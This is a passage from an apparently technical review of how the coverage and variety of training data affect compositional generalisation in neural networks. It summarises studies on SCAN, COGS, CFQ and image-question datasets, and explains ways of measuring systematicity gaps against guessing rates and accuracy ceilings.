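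In one version, all the templates used the same kind of filler but put the fact in different places. If a fact had appeared in only one or two templates during training, the transformer made severe errors when the fact appeared in the others, and further training helped little. In another version, the templates used different filler but put the fact in the same places, and training on only one or two templates delayed success slightly. In both versions, the transformer recalled the facts almost perfectly in the templates it had trained on. Training on few templates therefore hurt mainly when the test also put the fact in a new position.

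Wider coverage took longer to help. After about 3,000 training steps, facts seen in a moderate number of templates did best. By 16,000 steps, facts seen in most of the templates did better. An experimenter who stops every run early could wrongly conclude that wide coverage hurts.

Behnia and colleagues also found that narrow coverage affects which solution training reaches, not whether the network can represent a better one. They took the embeddings and the output layer (which turns the last internal state into a prediction) from a network trained on nine templates per fact, and froze them in a network trained on one template per fact. This improved recall in new templates, even though the network had the same narrow data as the ones that failed. Replacing the output layer alone did not help.

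### Evidence that two entities are interchangeable

In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation, which can be counted out by hand, for why extra contexts would help when the entity's underlying fact is already in the training data. A network may learn that two pieces of input are interchangeable because they led to the same answers in training. It can then use what it learned about one to answer a question about the other.

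They call two fragments *functionally k-equivalent* if both appear in at least *k* of the same contexts in training and the answers agree in every shared context. A question is within the *k-coverage* of the training set if swapping functionally *k*-equivalent fragments, in one or more steps, can turn it into a trained question.

Tovin and Besk, from the worked example, both have code 23. Training states both codes and includes the last digit of each, so the names share two contexts if the stated code counts as one. Their answers agree in both, which makes the names 2-equivalent. Training also includes Besk's colour, green, so the question about Tovin's colour is within 2-coverage. Questions about Jarn are within 1-coverage but not 2-coverage, because Jarn has no trained tasks and shares only the stated code with the anchors that have the same code. Wend has six trained tasks and shares six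 or seven contexts with the anchors that could supply a missing answer. Training more tasks for a target adds evidence about which anchors it resembles.

Chang and colleagues tested how much evidence a network needs to generalise. Each of their questions has three symbols. One random lookup table turns the first two into a hidden middle symbol, and another turns that symbol and the third into the answer. With 50 symbols, a random guess is right 2% of the time. They trained transformers from scratch on a sample of questions that used 70% of the entries in each table. They then tested them on new questions that needed only entries used in training, and separately on questions that needed at least one unused entry.

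On the second test set, accuracy stayed at about 2% however long training lasted. No learner could do better, because the missing entries in a random table can't be inferred from the others. This limit applies to arbitrary tasks, like the colours in the worked example, but not necessarily to odd-or-even.

The first test set is more informative. A single shared context was not enough, since 5,000 training questions already put every question in this set within 1-coverage but were too few for the model to succeed. Even with 10,000 training questions and 50,000 passes through them, the test questions with the fewest shared contexts improved late, while those with more improved much faster. Accuracy on the whole set jumped from failure to near-complete success at about 20,000 training questions, a third of the roughly 61,000 possible ones.

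Chang and colleagues sampled the training questions at random, without setting each item's *k* in advance. Fragments with more shared contexts therefore probably also appeared in more examples, so this comparison separates the first two kinds of coverage less cleanly than the one by Behnia and colleagues.

They also proved how much data a learner needs if it can generalise only within *k*-coverage. With *n* symbols, it needs about

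$$n^{\,2.5 - 0.5/k}$$

training questions, ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2 for *k* = 1 and 2.25 for *k* = 2, and approaches 2.5 as *k* grows. The transformers' measured exponent was 2.26, close to the value for two shared contexts. At that rate, doubling the number of symbols requires nearly five times as many training questions. The exponent hardly changed between networks of 68 million and 1.5 billion weights, which suggests that a larger network does not make up for missing contexts in this kind of task.

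### Measuring the mismatch between training and test

Counting contexts does not capture the third kind of coverage, the match of positions. Pruthi and colleagues measure it for tasks in which a network applies several functions to a string of letters, one after another. For each position in the sequence, they compare how often each function occurs there in the test and in training. With *m* positions, the position-wise divergence is

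$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t} P^{\text{test}}_j(t)\,\ln\frac{P^{\text{test}}_j(t)}{P^{\text{train}}_j(t)}$$

where $P_j(t)$ is the share of sequences that have function $t$ at position $j$. It is zero if the shares match everywhere, and infinite if the test puts a function in a position where it never occurred in training. The pair-wise divergence, $D_{\text{pair}}$, applies the same comparison to pairs of neighbouring functions, such as "sort, then shift", wherever in the sequence they occur.

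Take three functions: *sort* puts the letters in alphabetical order, *shift* replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet, and *filter* keeps only the vowels. If each occurs once per sequence, there are six possible orders. Training uses three of them and the test uses the other three:

| Order | Share of training | Share of test |
|---|---|---|
| sort, shift, filter | 80% | – |
| shift, filter, sort | 10% | – |
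| filter, sort, shift | 10% | – |
| sort, filter, shift | – | 1/3 |
| filter, shift, sort | – | 1/3 |
| shift, sort, filter | – | 1/3 |

In first position, training has *sort* 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, while the test has each of them a third of the time. The sum for that position is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\ln\tfrac{1/3}{0.8} + 2\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\ln\tfrac{1/3}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51$$

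The other two positions give the same value, so $D_{\text{pos}}$ is 0.51. If the three training orders were equally common, $D_{\text{pos}}$ would be 0. The number of examples with each function is the same in both cases, because every sequence contains all three. But no neighbouring pair in the test occurs in training in either case, so $D_{\text{pair}}$ is infinite even when $D_{\text{pos}}$ is 0.

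Pruthi and colleagues created increasingly divergent training and test sets by making some functions more likely at certain positions in training and the others more likely at those positions in the test. At the strongest setting, a favoured function had 220 times the weight of a disfavoured one. They trained three-layer transformers with five seeds, some models to give only the final answer and others to write out the result of each step.

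As the position-wise divergence rose, accuracy fell steadily for both kinds of model. Among the models that wrote out their steps, it fell more for those that label each token with its absolute position than for those that use the distances between tokens. The effect of pair-wise divergence depended on the task. It reduced accuracy on string functions like those above, where different sequences can amount to the same function and so offer shortcuts. On random letter substitutions, it had little effect until the test used pairs that were practically absent from training.

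Skewed sampling also repeats a few sequences many times. At the strongest setting, a training set of 360 sequences contained only 50 different ones. To correct for this, Pruthi and colleagues trained other models on equally few different sequences, chosen without skew. The mismatch in positions still lowered accuracy on the string functions, though by less than before this correction. On the letter substitutions, the mismatch accounted for nearly the whole drop.

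### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

Keysers and colleagues split their data so that individual parts have matched frequencies in training and test but appear in different combinations. For example, a network might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and be tested on "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Each name, verb and question form is equally common in both sets.

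In CFQ, their question dataset, the parts ("atoms") are the rules that generate the questions, and the combinations ("compounds") are groups of rules that apply together. For both, they calculate a divergence between training and test:

$$D = 1 - \sum_i p_i^{\,\alpha}\, q_i^{\,1-\alpha}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of item $i$ in training and $q_i$ its share in the test. The exponent $\alpha$ is 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. If a compound is ten times rarer in training than in the test, its term in the sum is only about 20% smaller than if the shares were equal, but if it never occurs in training, the term is zero. Compound divergence therefore depends mainly on whether training includes each compound at all. For atoms, the same tenfold difference shrinks the term by 68%, so a low atom divergence requires closely matched frequencies.

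Keysers and colleagues searched for splits with the highest compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. Three kinds of network answered 97% to 99% of questions correctly on a random split of CFQ, but 15% to 19% on the high-divergence splits, with about 96,000 training questions. Across many splits, compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while the difference in length between training and test examples explained 11% to 22%.

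Matching the atoms holds the first kind of coverage constant, while compound divergence combines the other two. A high divergence means that the parts occur in new combinations, but it does not show whether a rule is in a new position or next to a new neighbour, which Pruthi and colleagues' two measures distinguish.

Moisio and colleagues found a case in which accuracy rose with compound divergence, the opposite of what the measure is supposed to predict. They added invented verbs to SCAN's training set and tested on "jump", and across 24 datasets the correlation between accuracy and divergence was 0.94. The formula for divergence helps explain this. If combinations with verbs that never occur in the test come to make up half of the training data, the training share of every combination in the test is halved. Divergence therefore rises, even though the training data still include all the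 relevant contexts they had before.

The two findings do not strictly conflict, because atom divergence also rose in Moisio and colleagues' datasets, whereas Keysers and colleagues deliberately kept it low. Compound divergence is therefore a good guide to the difficulty of different splits of one fixed dataset, but it can be misleading when the training sets differ in content.

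## How varied the other training examples are

Whether a network generalises to a target entity can depend on the other training examples, even when the target's own examples stay the same. In the SCAN "jump" test, all the network's evidence about how verbs behave in longer commands comes from "walk", "run" and "look". The network can learn that "twice" repeats whatever action the verb names, or it can learn "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice" as separate facts, and likewise for "thrice", "opposite left" and the other modifiers. Both fit the training data, but only the rule covers "jump twice". Storing the separate facts takes little capacity with three verbs and much more with a hundred, while the rule takes the same capacity either way.

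A network that has learned the rule treats the verb as a variable, a slot that takes any filler. *Variety* is the number of different fillers that occur in a slot during training, and how evenly the examples are spread among them. Chang and colleagues' count of shared contexts does not measure variety, because "jump" shares one context (the one-word command) with each of the other verbs, whether there are three of them or a hundred.

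### Filling a pattern and composing one

A new verb like "jump" poses two problems at once, since the network must learn the word and also use it in new places. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, removed the first problem by testing only well-trained words. Their main example was "around right", which means turning right and performing the action, four times over. They trained the recurrent network that had done best overall in Lake and Baroni's experiments, five times for each of four splits:

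| Held out of training | Still in training, for example | Accuracy on held-out commands |
|---|---|---|
| "jump around right" | "walk around right", "jump around left" | 98.4% |
| Any verb with "opposite right" | "walk right", "jump opposite left" | 47.6% |
| Any verb with "right" alone | "walk around right", "jump left" | 23.5% |
| Any verb with "around right" | "walk right", "jump around left" | 2.5% |

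In the first split, the network only has to put a familiar verb into a familiar pattern. In the other three it has to work out the pattern itself, from its parts and from the way "left" and "right" mirror each other everywhere else. Length does not explain the failures, because "walk right" is shorter than most of the commands in training. Oddly, the network could carry out "jump right after walk around right" correctly but, given "walk around right" on its own, turned left once instead of right.

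Loula and colleagues then varied how many verbs appeared with "around right" in training, and always tested on "jump around right". One verb was enough for nearly perfect accuracy. That verb added about 1,100 commands to the training set, so they also tried adding its commands gradually. Accuracy reached about 70% with 64 commands and was highest with 512. They took the gradual improvement as evidence that the network was accumulating cases of "around right" rather than assembling its meaning from "around" and "right".

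One filler was enough here, whereas three were too few for Lake and Baroni's "jump". This is probably because Loula and colleagues' network had been trained on "jump" in every other pattern, which gave it plenty of evidence that "jump" behaves like "look". The variety of fillers a slot needs in training therefore seems to depend on how much the network has learned about the entity that must go there.

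### More verbs, no more data

Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, returned to the harder case, in which the target word appears in training only once, by itself. They kept the single example of "jump" and the 7,706 test commands, but added new verbs to the rest of the training set, such as "swim" and "clap", that follow the same grammar as "walk". Each new verb came with its one-word command and a sample of longer ones. They discarded some of the original examples to keep the training set from growing beyond its initial size of about 13,200.

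Both transformers and recurrent networks became more accurate as the number of verbs rose, and the transformers became nearly perfect. Scores varied widely across five seeds, though less so as verbs were added. *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization* (2023) replicated the effect and extended it to other tests, training every model in a comparison for the same number of steps. Moisio and colleagues, using 14 seeds per training set, found that many verbs may be needed. Their transformers got 3% of the "jump" commands right with ten added verbs and no other change, and 93% with 90 added verbs.

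Patel and colleagues ran several checks on what the added verbs had achieved:

- They replaced the one-word "jump" with a single longer command, such as "jump twice". With the original three verbs the networks still scored near zero, and with 100 verbs they were nearly perfect.
- They added nine more words that, like "jump", occurred only by themselves. With 100 ordinary verbs in training, the best transformer got 94.5% of 77,060 commands with the ten isolated words right.
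- They ran the experiment in reverse on COGS. They kept the training set at 2,500 examples and removed ordinary words from it, and accuracy on the isolated words fell.

A fourth check is whether the target word's output appears in other training examples, which can make a high score too easy to get. Patel and colleagues changed only the meaning of "jump" in the original SCAN data, so that it translated into WALK. A transformer then scored almost perfectly without any added verbs. WALK already occurred in many longer answers, as the output for "turn left" does. If the added examples in an experiment on variety contain the target word's output, the result will be weak evidence about the effect of variety.

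### Each filler needs several uses

A long list of verbs does not help if most of them hardly occur. In one set of experiments, Patel and colleagues gave 10% of the verbs 500 longer commands each, 30% ten each, and the remaining 60% only one. The transformers struggled to generalise, but they did well when the number of commands per verb rose more gently, either linearly or with the square of the verb's rank (1, 4, 9 and so on). When every verb had the same number of commands, adding verbs reduced the total amount of data needed, and some transformers did well with only 2,000 examples, less than a fifth of the original training set.

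The added fillers also have to be of the right kind. Moisio and colleagues varied verbs and sentence patterns separately in 120 versions of SCAN. Adding 90 invented patterns for combining a verb with a direction raised accuracy on "jump" from 3% to 14% when there were ten added verbs, but lowered it from 93% to 76% when there were 90 added verbs. The researchers attribute the drop to the fixed size of the training sets, since each new pattern leaves fewer examples for every verb.

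In one of their COGS tests, Moisio and colleagues used phrases like "the cake on the plate" as subjects after training models on them only as objects. They also added another kind of phrase to the training data, such as "a dog eating a bone". When the new phrases appeared only as subjects, accuracy stayed at 0.2%. When they appeared as both subjects and objects, it rose to 32%, with a standard deviation of 18 points across runs. The new phrases have to occur both where the test phrases occur in training and where the test will put them. Otherwise, the training data gives no evidence that the two kinds of phrase are interchangeable. Adding seven verb tenses, which do not change the noun phrases, made no clear difference.

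### What changes inside the network

Patel and colleagues found that the more verbs they added, the closer the embedding of "jump" came to those of the ordinary verbs, by three different measures of distance. This fits Lake and Baroni's observation that, in their failing networks, the embedding of "jump" did not resemble those of known verbs. If the embeddings are close, the later layers are likely to process "jump" as they process "walk". Patel and colleagues offer this only as a possible reason for the networks' success, since a correlation cannot show that closer embeddings cause it.

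Another of their experiments supports the idea. They trained a transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, then fine-tuned it on the original SCAN training set, with its three ordinary verbs and its isolated "jump". The transformer generalised very poorly when fine-tuning could change all the weights, but almost perfectly when they froze the other layers and fine-tuned only the embeddings and the output layer. The frozen layers already contained rules that worked for any verb, so fine-tuning only had to give the new words suitable embeddings. When all the weights could change, the same data evidently moved the network away from those rules. Behnia and colleagues got their improvement by freezing the opposite parts, the embeddings and the output layer, so variety in earlier training can apparently leave something reusable in either part of the network.

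Patel and colleagues found that larger transformers did worse on "jump", even though every size was nearly perfect on a random split of SCAN. They suspect that on such small datasets a larger network memorises the training pairs. Adding verbs to the training data made the larger networks less prone to this.

### Measuring variety in bits

Entropy combines the number of fillers and the evenness of their spread in one figure, and Wold and colleagues used it to grade the difficulty of a test. Their commands use eight verbs and join two clauses with "and" or "after", as in "squat twice and crawl opposite left". One verb, say "jump", never occurs in the first clause of an "and" command in training but always does in the test. The commands with "after" mirror this arrangement, so "jump" still occurs in both first and second clauses during training, which makes the test milder than Hadley's strong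 level.

Wold and colleagues then varied which verbs occur in the second clause during training. If $p(v)$ is the share of second clauses that contain verb $v$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log_2 p(v)$$

If the second clause always contains "jump", $H$ is 0. The other seven verbs then appear only in first clauses and "jump" only in second ones, so the "and" commands give no evidence that a verb can appear in either position. If all eight verbs are equally common, each contributes $\tfrac{1}{8} \times 3$, and $H$ reaches its maximum of 3 bits.

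Two methods can raise the entropy from 0 to 3 bits. *Vertical scaling* uses all the verbs from the start and gradually evens out their shares of the clauses. *Horizontal scaling* adds one verb at a time and keeps the shares equal. The two methods can produce the same entropy from very different data. At 2 bits, the horizontal version has four verbs with a quarter of the clauses each, while the vertical version has all eight, with "jump" in about 63% of the clauses and each of the others in about 5%.

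Wold and colleagues trained three ordinary kinds of network with five seeds each, and accuracy rose with entropy for all of them. With vertical scaling, the transformer beat the recurrent and convolutional networks at every entropy level. With horizontal scaling, the three were about equal. At 2 bits, the transformer was close to 100% in the vertical version but only around 80% in the horizontal one, so it handled seven rare verbs better than four missing ones. The other two networks, by contrast, gained more from the increase from 1 to 2 bits when it came from extra verbs.

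The amount of data did not explain the trend, since the transformer did about as well with 3,000 different examples as with 6,000. Larger networks did no better either. Transformers that label tokens with their absolute positions did better at every level than those that use relative positions, the reverse of what Pruthi and colleagues found for models that write out their steps. This may be because the verb always comes first in its clause in Wold and colleagues' commands.

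Applying the formula to Patel and colleagues' skewed training sets helps explain their failure. With 100 verbs, the ten common ones would account for about 93% of the longer commands. The entropy would be about 3.8 bits, roughly what 14 equally common verbs would give, whereas 100 equally common verbs would give 6.6. (The two experiments measure different slots, so the numbers are not directly comparable with Wold and colleagues' scale.)

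All the ordinary networks did poorly at 1 bit. A fourth network solved the task at every level, including 0 bits. It is wired to treat all verbs alike, and its designers had to specify by hand which words are verbs. So even the least varied training set contains enough information for a learner built to treat verbs as interchangeable.

### Partners and attributes in image questions

Two studies using questions about images controlled the variety of training examples more directly than most of the text studies had. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, built SQOOP, a dataset of small pictures that each contain five letters or digits. Every question asks whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another, and the 36 characters give 5,040 possible questions. In training, each character on the left-hand side of a question is paired with a fixed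 number of the 35 possible characters on the right, from 1 to 18 depending on the training set. The test uses the remaining pairs. Every training set has a million examples, so sets with fewer partners have more pictures for each question.

With one partner per character, a network can learn that a question beginning with A always ends with B, and never needs to read the second character. The error rates fell as the number of partners rose:

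| Partners per character | MAC | Attention N2NMN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7% | 27.2% |
| 2 | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| 18 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

MAC is a general-purpose network for questions about images. Attention N2NMN consists of three modules in a fixed tree, two of which feed the third, and learns which words of the question each module should use. When the experimenters also fixed that choice, so that one module looked for each character and the third compared their locations, the network was nearly perfect even with one partner. It scored barely above chance when they connected the same modules in a chain. FiLM, another general-purpose network, got 34.7% of the questions wrong with one partner. Like MAC, it got under 1% wrong when training included all the pairs.

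Individual runs differed in ways the averages don't show. With one partner, three of 15 MAC runs had an error rate of about 0.5%, and in those runs separate units of the network had learned to focus on each of the two characters. The failed runs used the same training data and design, so whether the network found a general solution depended on chance. Training with more partners made it more likely to find one.

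One limit of SQOOP is that adding partners changes the training of every character, including those in the test questions, so variety and coverage change together. Patel and colleagues separated the two by leaving the training for "jump" unchanged. Researchers still use the number of partners to set the difficulty of a test. *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (2026) does so, with the caution that success on such simple spatial relations is evidence of recombination, not of compositional reasoning in general.

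In *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked whether more training data could make up for less variety in that data. They used computer-generated scenes of blocks that differ in size, colour, material and shape. For each of 29 pairs of attributes, such as "rubber cylinder", they removed the pair from both the pictures and the questions in training. They then measured the systematicity gap, which is the difference between accuracy on questions about familiar pairs and accuracy on questions about the missing pair.

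Their main model was LXMERT, a transformer that handles text and images. As they increased the training data to 560,000 questions, the average gap levelled off at 5 to 6 percentage points. The gap varied with how many combinations exist for the missing pair's type. For types with six combinations, such as material and shape (two materials and three shapes), it settled at 7 to 14 points. For types with 16 or 24, it was usually close to zero.

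This comparison is confounded because every type with 16 or more combinations involves colour, which might just be easier to recombine. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment on colour and shape alone, with 4, 8, 16 or 24 colour-shape combinations in training. The gap was larger with fewer combinations, so variety matters even when the kind of attribute stays the same.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, reached the same conclusion with image recognition networks. Generalisation improved with more values per attribute and more combinations per value, but not with more pictures of the same combinations. They also proved that two combinations per value can be enough if the network represents each picture as a sum of separate parts, such as one for colour and one for shape. For example, subtracting the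 representation of a blue square from that of a red square leaves the difference between red and blue, and adding this to the representation of a blue circle gives that of a red circle, even if the network has never seen one. In their experiments, the networks represented pictures this way only when the training data were highly varied. They picked the best version of each network by its score on the test combinations, so their accuracies are upper limits.

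### Hidden ability or easier test?

Patel and colleagues conclude that earlier work underestimated ordinary networks. They kept the networks' design, the single example of "jump" and the test the same. They argue that if a transformer can go from near-zero to near-perfect accuracy under those conditions, its design cannot have been what prevented it from generalising. The successful MAC runs also support this conclusion, since they needed no extra variety.

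The opposing reading is that a hundred verbs make the test easier. Lake and Baroni had asked whether a network would infer a general rule from a few verbs, and the answer to that question has not changed. People seem able to do this, though adults have a lifetime of experience with language. Patel and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which people learned the meanings of a few invented words and combined them correctly, and the dataset based on those experiments has only 14 training examples. Wold and colleagues make a similar distinction, counting success at high entropy as real generalisation but regarding low entropy as the unsolved problem.

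Both readings are partly right, because they answer different questions. The experiments show that an ordinary network can represent a rule with a variable, and that training will find such a rule if the examples include enough different fillers. They do not show that the network is predisposed to learn such rules, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about. The generalisation is also incomplete. Moisio and colleagues note that accuracy typically levels off just short of 100%. Some of Bahdanau and colleagues' MAC and FiLM runs still got about 2% of questions wrong with 18 partners, which the researchers counted as a failure because the questions were so simple.

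In a table of tasks and entities, therefore, failure at one level of variety does not show that a network is unable to generalise. The worked example has fairly high variety, since each task occurs with 105 different anchors. An experimenter could reduce this to 50 by using one anchor per code, training it on all eight tasks, and repeating those examples to keep the total number of presentations the same. The targets' own training would not change, and every task would still be paired with every code, but the anchors would have no blank cells left for validation. Going below 50 would require fewer codes, because otherwise the network could not learn some of the arbitrary colours. If accuracy on the targets is high with 120 anchors and low with 50, the network can learn the tasks as rules but needs more than 50 anchors to do so.

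## What a drop in accuracy shows

Suppose a network trained on the worked example answers 70% of the held-out questions correctly. Whether this result is excellent or poor depends on the network's accuracy on comparable questions it trained on, how often guessing would give the right answer, and how reliably it has learned the codes and the tasks.

### The systematicity gap

The *systematicity gap* compares held-out cells with a matched baseline. For targets with $k$ trained tasks, it is

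$$\text{gap}_k = B_k - A_k$$

where $A_k$ is the accuracy on their held-out cells and $B_k$ is the accuracy on matching cells that training did include. The match for Tovin's colour is Besk's colour, because Besk is an anchor with the same code. The design provides a match for every blank cell, even for targets with no trained tasks. The experimenter should ask the baseline questions in a new wording, so that the network cannot just complete a string from its training data. (Some researchers subtract the other way round. A model that gets 95% on familiar pairs and 80% on a missing pair has a gap of 15 points by this formula, and of −15% in the paper by Berlot-Attwell and colleagues.)

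Raw gaps are misleading when the answers to some tasks are easier to guess than others. Suppose a network works out half of the held-out answers and guesses the rest. It will score 75% on odd-or-even and 51% on twice the code. With a baseline of 98%, the gaps are 23 and 47 points, although the network generalises equally well on both tasks. The usual correction is $(A - g)/(1 - g)$, where $A$ is the measured accuracy and $g$ is the accuracy of guessing. It gives 50% for both tasks.

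The guessing rate $g$ should be the accuracy of the best guessing strategy, which may be to give the same answer every time. In the simplest test from Berlot-Attwell and colleagues' study, the model must say whether the one object in a picture has a given pair of attributes, and a model that always answers no scores 75%. A score of 80% on this test would be 20% after the correction.

The limit that imperfect recall sets on accuracy drops further if the network sometimes misapplies a rule. If it recalls the code 97% of the time and then applies the rule correctly 95% of the time, the most to expect is 0.97 × 0.95, or about 92%. Lucky guesses add a little when the network has forgotten the code, so the ceiling for a task is

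$$C = rs + (1 - r)\,g$$

where $r$ is the recall of the codes and $s$ is the accuracy of the rule once the code is known. This comes to nearly 94% for odd-or-even and about 93% on average over the eight tasks.

Asking the network for the codes directly gives $r$. Measuring $s$ is harder, because the network only meets the tasks in questions about names. The anchors' held-out cells give one estimate. If the network gets 92% of these right and recalls 97% of the anchors' codes, $s$ is about 95%. But if the network sometimes fails to combine names and tasks even for anchors, this method underestimates $s$ and the ceiling, which hides part of the failure.

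Accuracy can then be expressed as a share of what was achievable beyond guessing:

$$S_k = \frac{A_k - g}{C - g}$$

With a ceiling of 93% and average guessing at 14.5%, the network that scored 70% achieved about 71% of the possible improvement over guessing. If it had recalled only three-quarters of the codes, its ceiling would have been 75%, and the same score would be 92% of the possible improvement. This percentage is best calculated for each task before averaging, since tasks differ in $g$ and often in $s$.

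### Three ideal learners

How accuracy changes with coverage can show what kind of learner produced the gap, but the gap at one level of coverage cannot. Three idealised learners illustrate this. A *lookup learner* stores the trained cells and guesses everywhere else. A *copying learner* finds the anchors whose trained answers most resemble the target's and gives their answer. A *rule learner* works out the answer from the code. The table shows accuracy on the targets' held-out cells, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. All the figures are invented.

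| Tasks trained per target | Lookup learner | Copying learner | Rule learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% (9–20) | 18% (11–26) | 93% (87–97) |
| 1 | 15% (9–21) | 31% (21–42) | 92% (86–97) |
| 2 | 14% (8–21) | 48% (36–60) | 93% (87–98) |
| 4 | 15% (7–23) | 72% (61–82) | 93% (86–98) |
| 6 | 14% (5–25) | 87% (75–96) | 92% (83–99) |

The lookup learner stays at chance and the rule learner stays at its ceiling. The copying learner improves, because each trained task gives it more evidence about which anchors to copy. How fast it improves is arbitrary. A copying learner that made perfect use of every trained answer would improve much faster, since a single answer to "twice the code" identifies the code.

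With a baseline of 98%, the rule learner has a gap of 5 or 6 points at every level, entirely because its recall and rule accuracy are imperfect. At six tasks, its interval overlaps with the copying learner's, so an experimenter who tested only well-covered entities could not distinguish the two. With no trained tasks, they differ by 75 points. A real network may behave differently from task to task, for example by learning odd-or-even as a rule but storing the arbitrary colours name by name, so the experimenter should draw a separate curve for each task.

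Answers about the same entity tend to be right or wrong together, so the intervals have to reflect the number of entities and seeds rather than the number of questions. If the network has forgotten Jarn's code, for example, it will probably get most of Jarn's eight questions wrong. The group with no trained tasks has 128 held-out cells, so five seeds give 640 answers. If 60% are right, treating the answers as independent gives an interval of about 4 percentage points either way. If all 40 answers about each entity were right or wrong together, there would be only 16 independent trials, and the interval would be 24 points either way.

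The true uncertainty lies between these extremes, and a bootstrap can estimate it. The experimenter draws 16 entities from the group and five seeds, both at random and allowing repeats, and averages the corresponding answers. After repeating this several thousand times, the experimenter takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval, which will be rough with only five seeds.

The experimenter should also report each seed separately. If three runs score 93% and two score 15%, the average is 62%, which is far from the score of any run. Bahdanau and colleagues' image networks showed the same kind of split between runs. Results can vary just as much with the choice of held-out combination. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran three seeds for each of their 29 missing pairs of attributes, and accuracy differed by around 25 points from pair to pair.

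### When similarity and the rule disagree

Coverage curves do not reveal every kind of copying. A learner that grouped names by their stated code and copied answers within each group would match the rule learner at every level of coverage. To distinguish copying by similarity from using rules, a test needs questions on which the two lead to different answers.

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted such a test from cognitive psychology. A learner has to call objects "dax" or "fep". Only colour matters: green objects are daxes and purple ones are feps. The test object is always a green circle, and only the training objects change:

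| Condition | Training objects | Rule learner's answer | Similarity learner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | The same, plus purple circle (fep) | dax | Undecided |
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Undecided | Undecided |

Under partial exposure, the training objects show that feps can have either shape, so a rule learner ignores shape. A similarity learner compares the green circle with everything it has seen and has no preference between the two labels, because the circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep. Accuracy in the zero-shot condition minus accuracy under partial exposure therefore measures how far a learner relies on similarity. This difference is zero for a pure rule learner. The cue-conflict condition shows which feature the learner learns more easily.

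Dasgupta and colleagues first checked the measure on methods whose behaviour they knew, using 20 runs each. It was zero for a linear classifier, which can only learn a simple rule, and large for a Gaussian process, which predicts from nearby training points. Small neural networks scored between the two, and larger ones relied more on similarity.

They then trained a recurrent network to label film reviews as positive or negative, with the presence of the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. When no training review contained the word, the network correctly labelled 84% of the test reviews that did. When the word occurred in training, but only in reviews of the opposite sentiment, accuracy fell to 30.1%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Part of this drop occurred because one word is easier to learn than sentiment. Under cue conflict, the network followed the word about 80% of the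 time. But in similar experiments with photographs of faces, partial exposure reduced accuracy even when the two features were equally easy to learn.

Partial exposure could cause the same problem in a table of tasks and entities. If the network associates Tovin's name with the one answer it trained on, it will do worse on Tovin's other tasks than on the same tasks for Jarn, who has no trained tasks. Marcus's word predictor had a similar problem, since training on "John blickets Susan" made it less likely to predict "Mary". A drop in the coverage curve from zero trained tasks to one is a sign of this problem, and none of the three ideal learners produces such a drop.

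Transformers can pass or fail the partial-exposure test depending on whether they store the labels in their weights or get them from the input. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, trained small transformers on objects with two features. In one version, each combination kept the same label throughout training, so the network had to store the labels in its weights. It then followed the rule completely on the held-out combination. In another version, each input included labelled examples, and the labels changed from one input to the next. On the held-out combination, the network chose the two candidate labels equally often, as a similarity learner would. The examples included a third label, so the experimenters could distinguish this even split from random guessing.

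Chan and colleagues also gave the examples as input to language models pretrained on web text. A model with 70 billion weights partly followed the rule, while one with a billion relied on similarity. Training data matter as well as size, since a small transformer learned to follow rules from the input after training on sequences that required it.

Nora Velt's birth year is stored in the weights, so the result for information stored there is the relevant one, and it is encouraging. But the network only had to ignore an irrelevant feature of an object in its input. A question about the decade Nora was born in is harder, because the network has to retrieve a year that the question does not mention.

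### How well people do

People also make mistakes when they combine things for the first time. Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, taught adults an invented language from 14 example instructions, each translated into a row of coloured circles. Four words each stood for one colour. Three others were functions. One repeated the preceding colour three times, another arranged two colours in an alternating pattern, and the third swapped the parts on either side of it. One colour word appeared only by itself in the examples, like "jump" in SCAN, but occurred in every test instruction.

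Participants got 88.0%, 83.3% and 86.4% of test instructions right when the three functions were tested separately, and 76.0% on longer instructions that combined functions. Recurrent networks trained on the same 14 examples never averaged more than 2.5% over five seeds.

The correction for parts also helps explain people's errors. The combined instructions all used the swapping function. If errors on each function are independent, people should get about 72% to 76% of the instructions that combine it with one other function right (0.864 × 0.833 and 0.864 × 0.880). They scored 76.0%. The comparison is rough, because fewer people completed the last stage and some instructions combined three functions. But it suggests that people made errors on the combinations because they had not fully learned the functions, not because combining them added difficulty. Since people were still wrong about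 a quarter of the time, a network does not need perfect accuracy to be as systematic as they were.

The human baseline also depends on which participants and answers the experimenters count. Lake and colleagues excluded participants who failed attention checks and dropped answers from stages that a participant had not mastered. Overall accuracy was 72.0% without any exclusions, compared with 84.3% on the three functions after exclusions.

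Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, report that people were 80.7% accurate over all ten test instructions. This appears to be the same experiment, since the number of participants, the exclusions and the error patterns match. In 24.4% of the errors, people translated word by word, as if the functions were colours.

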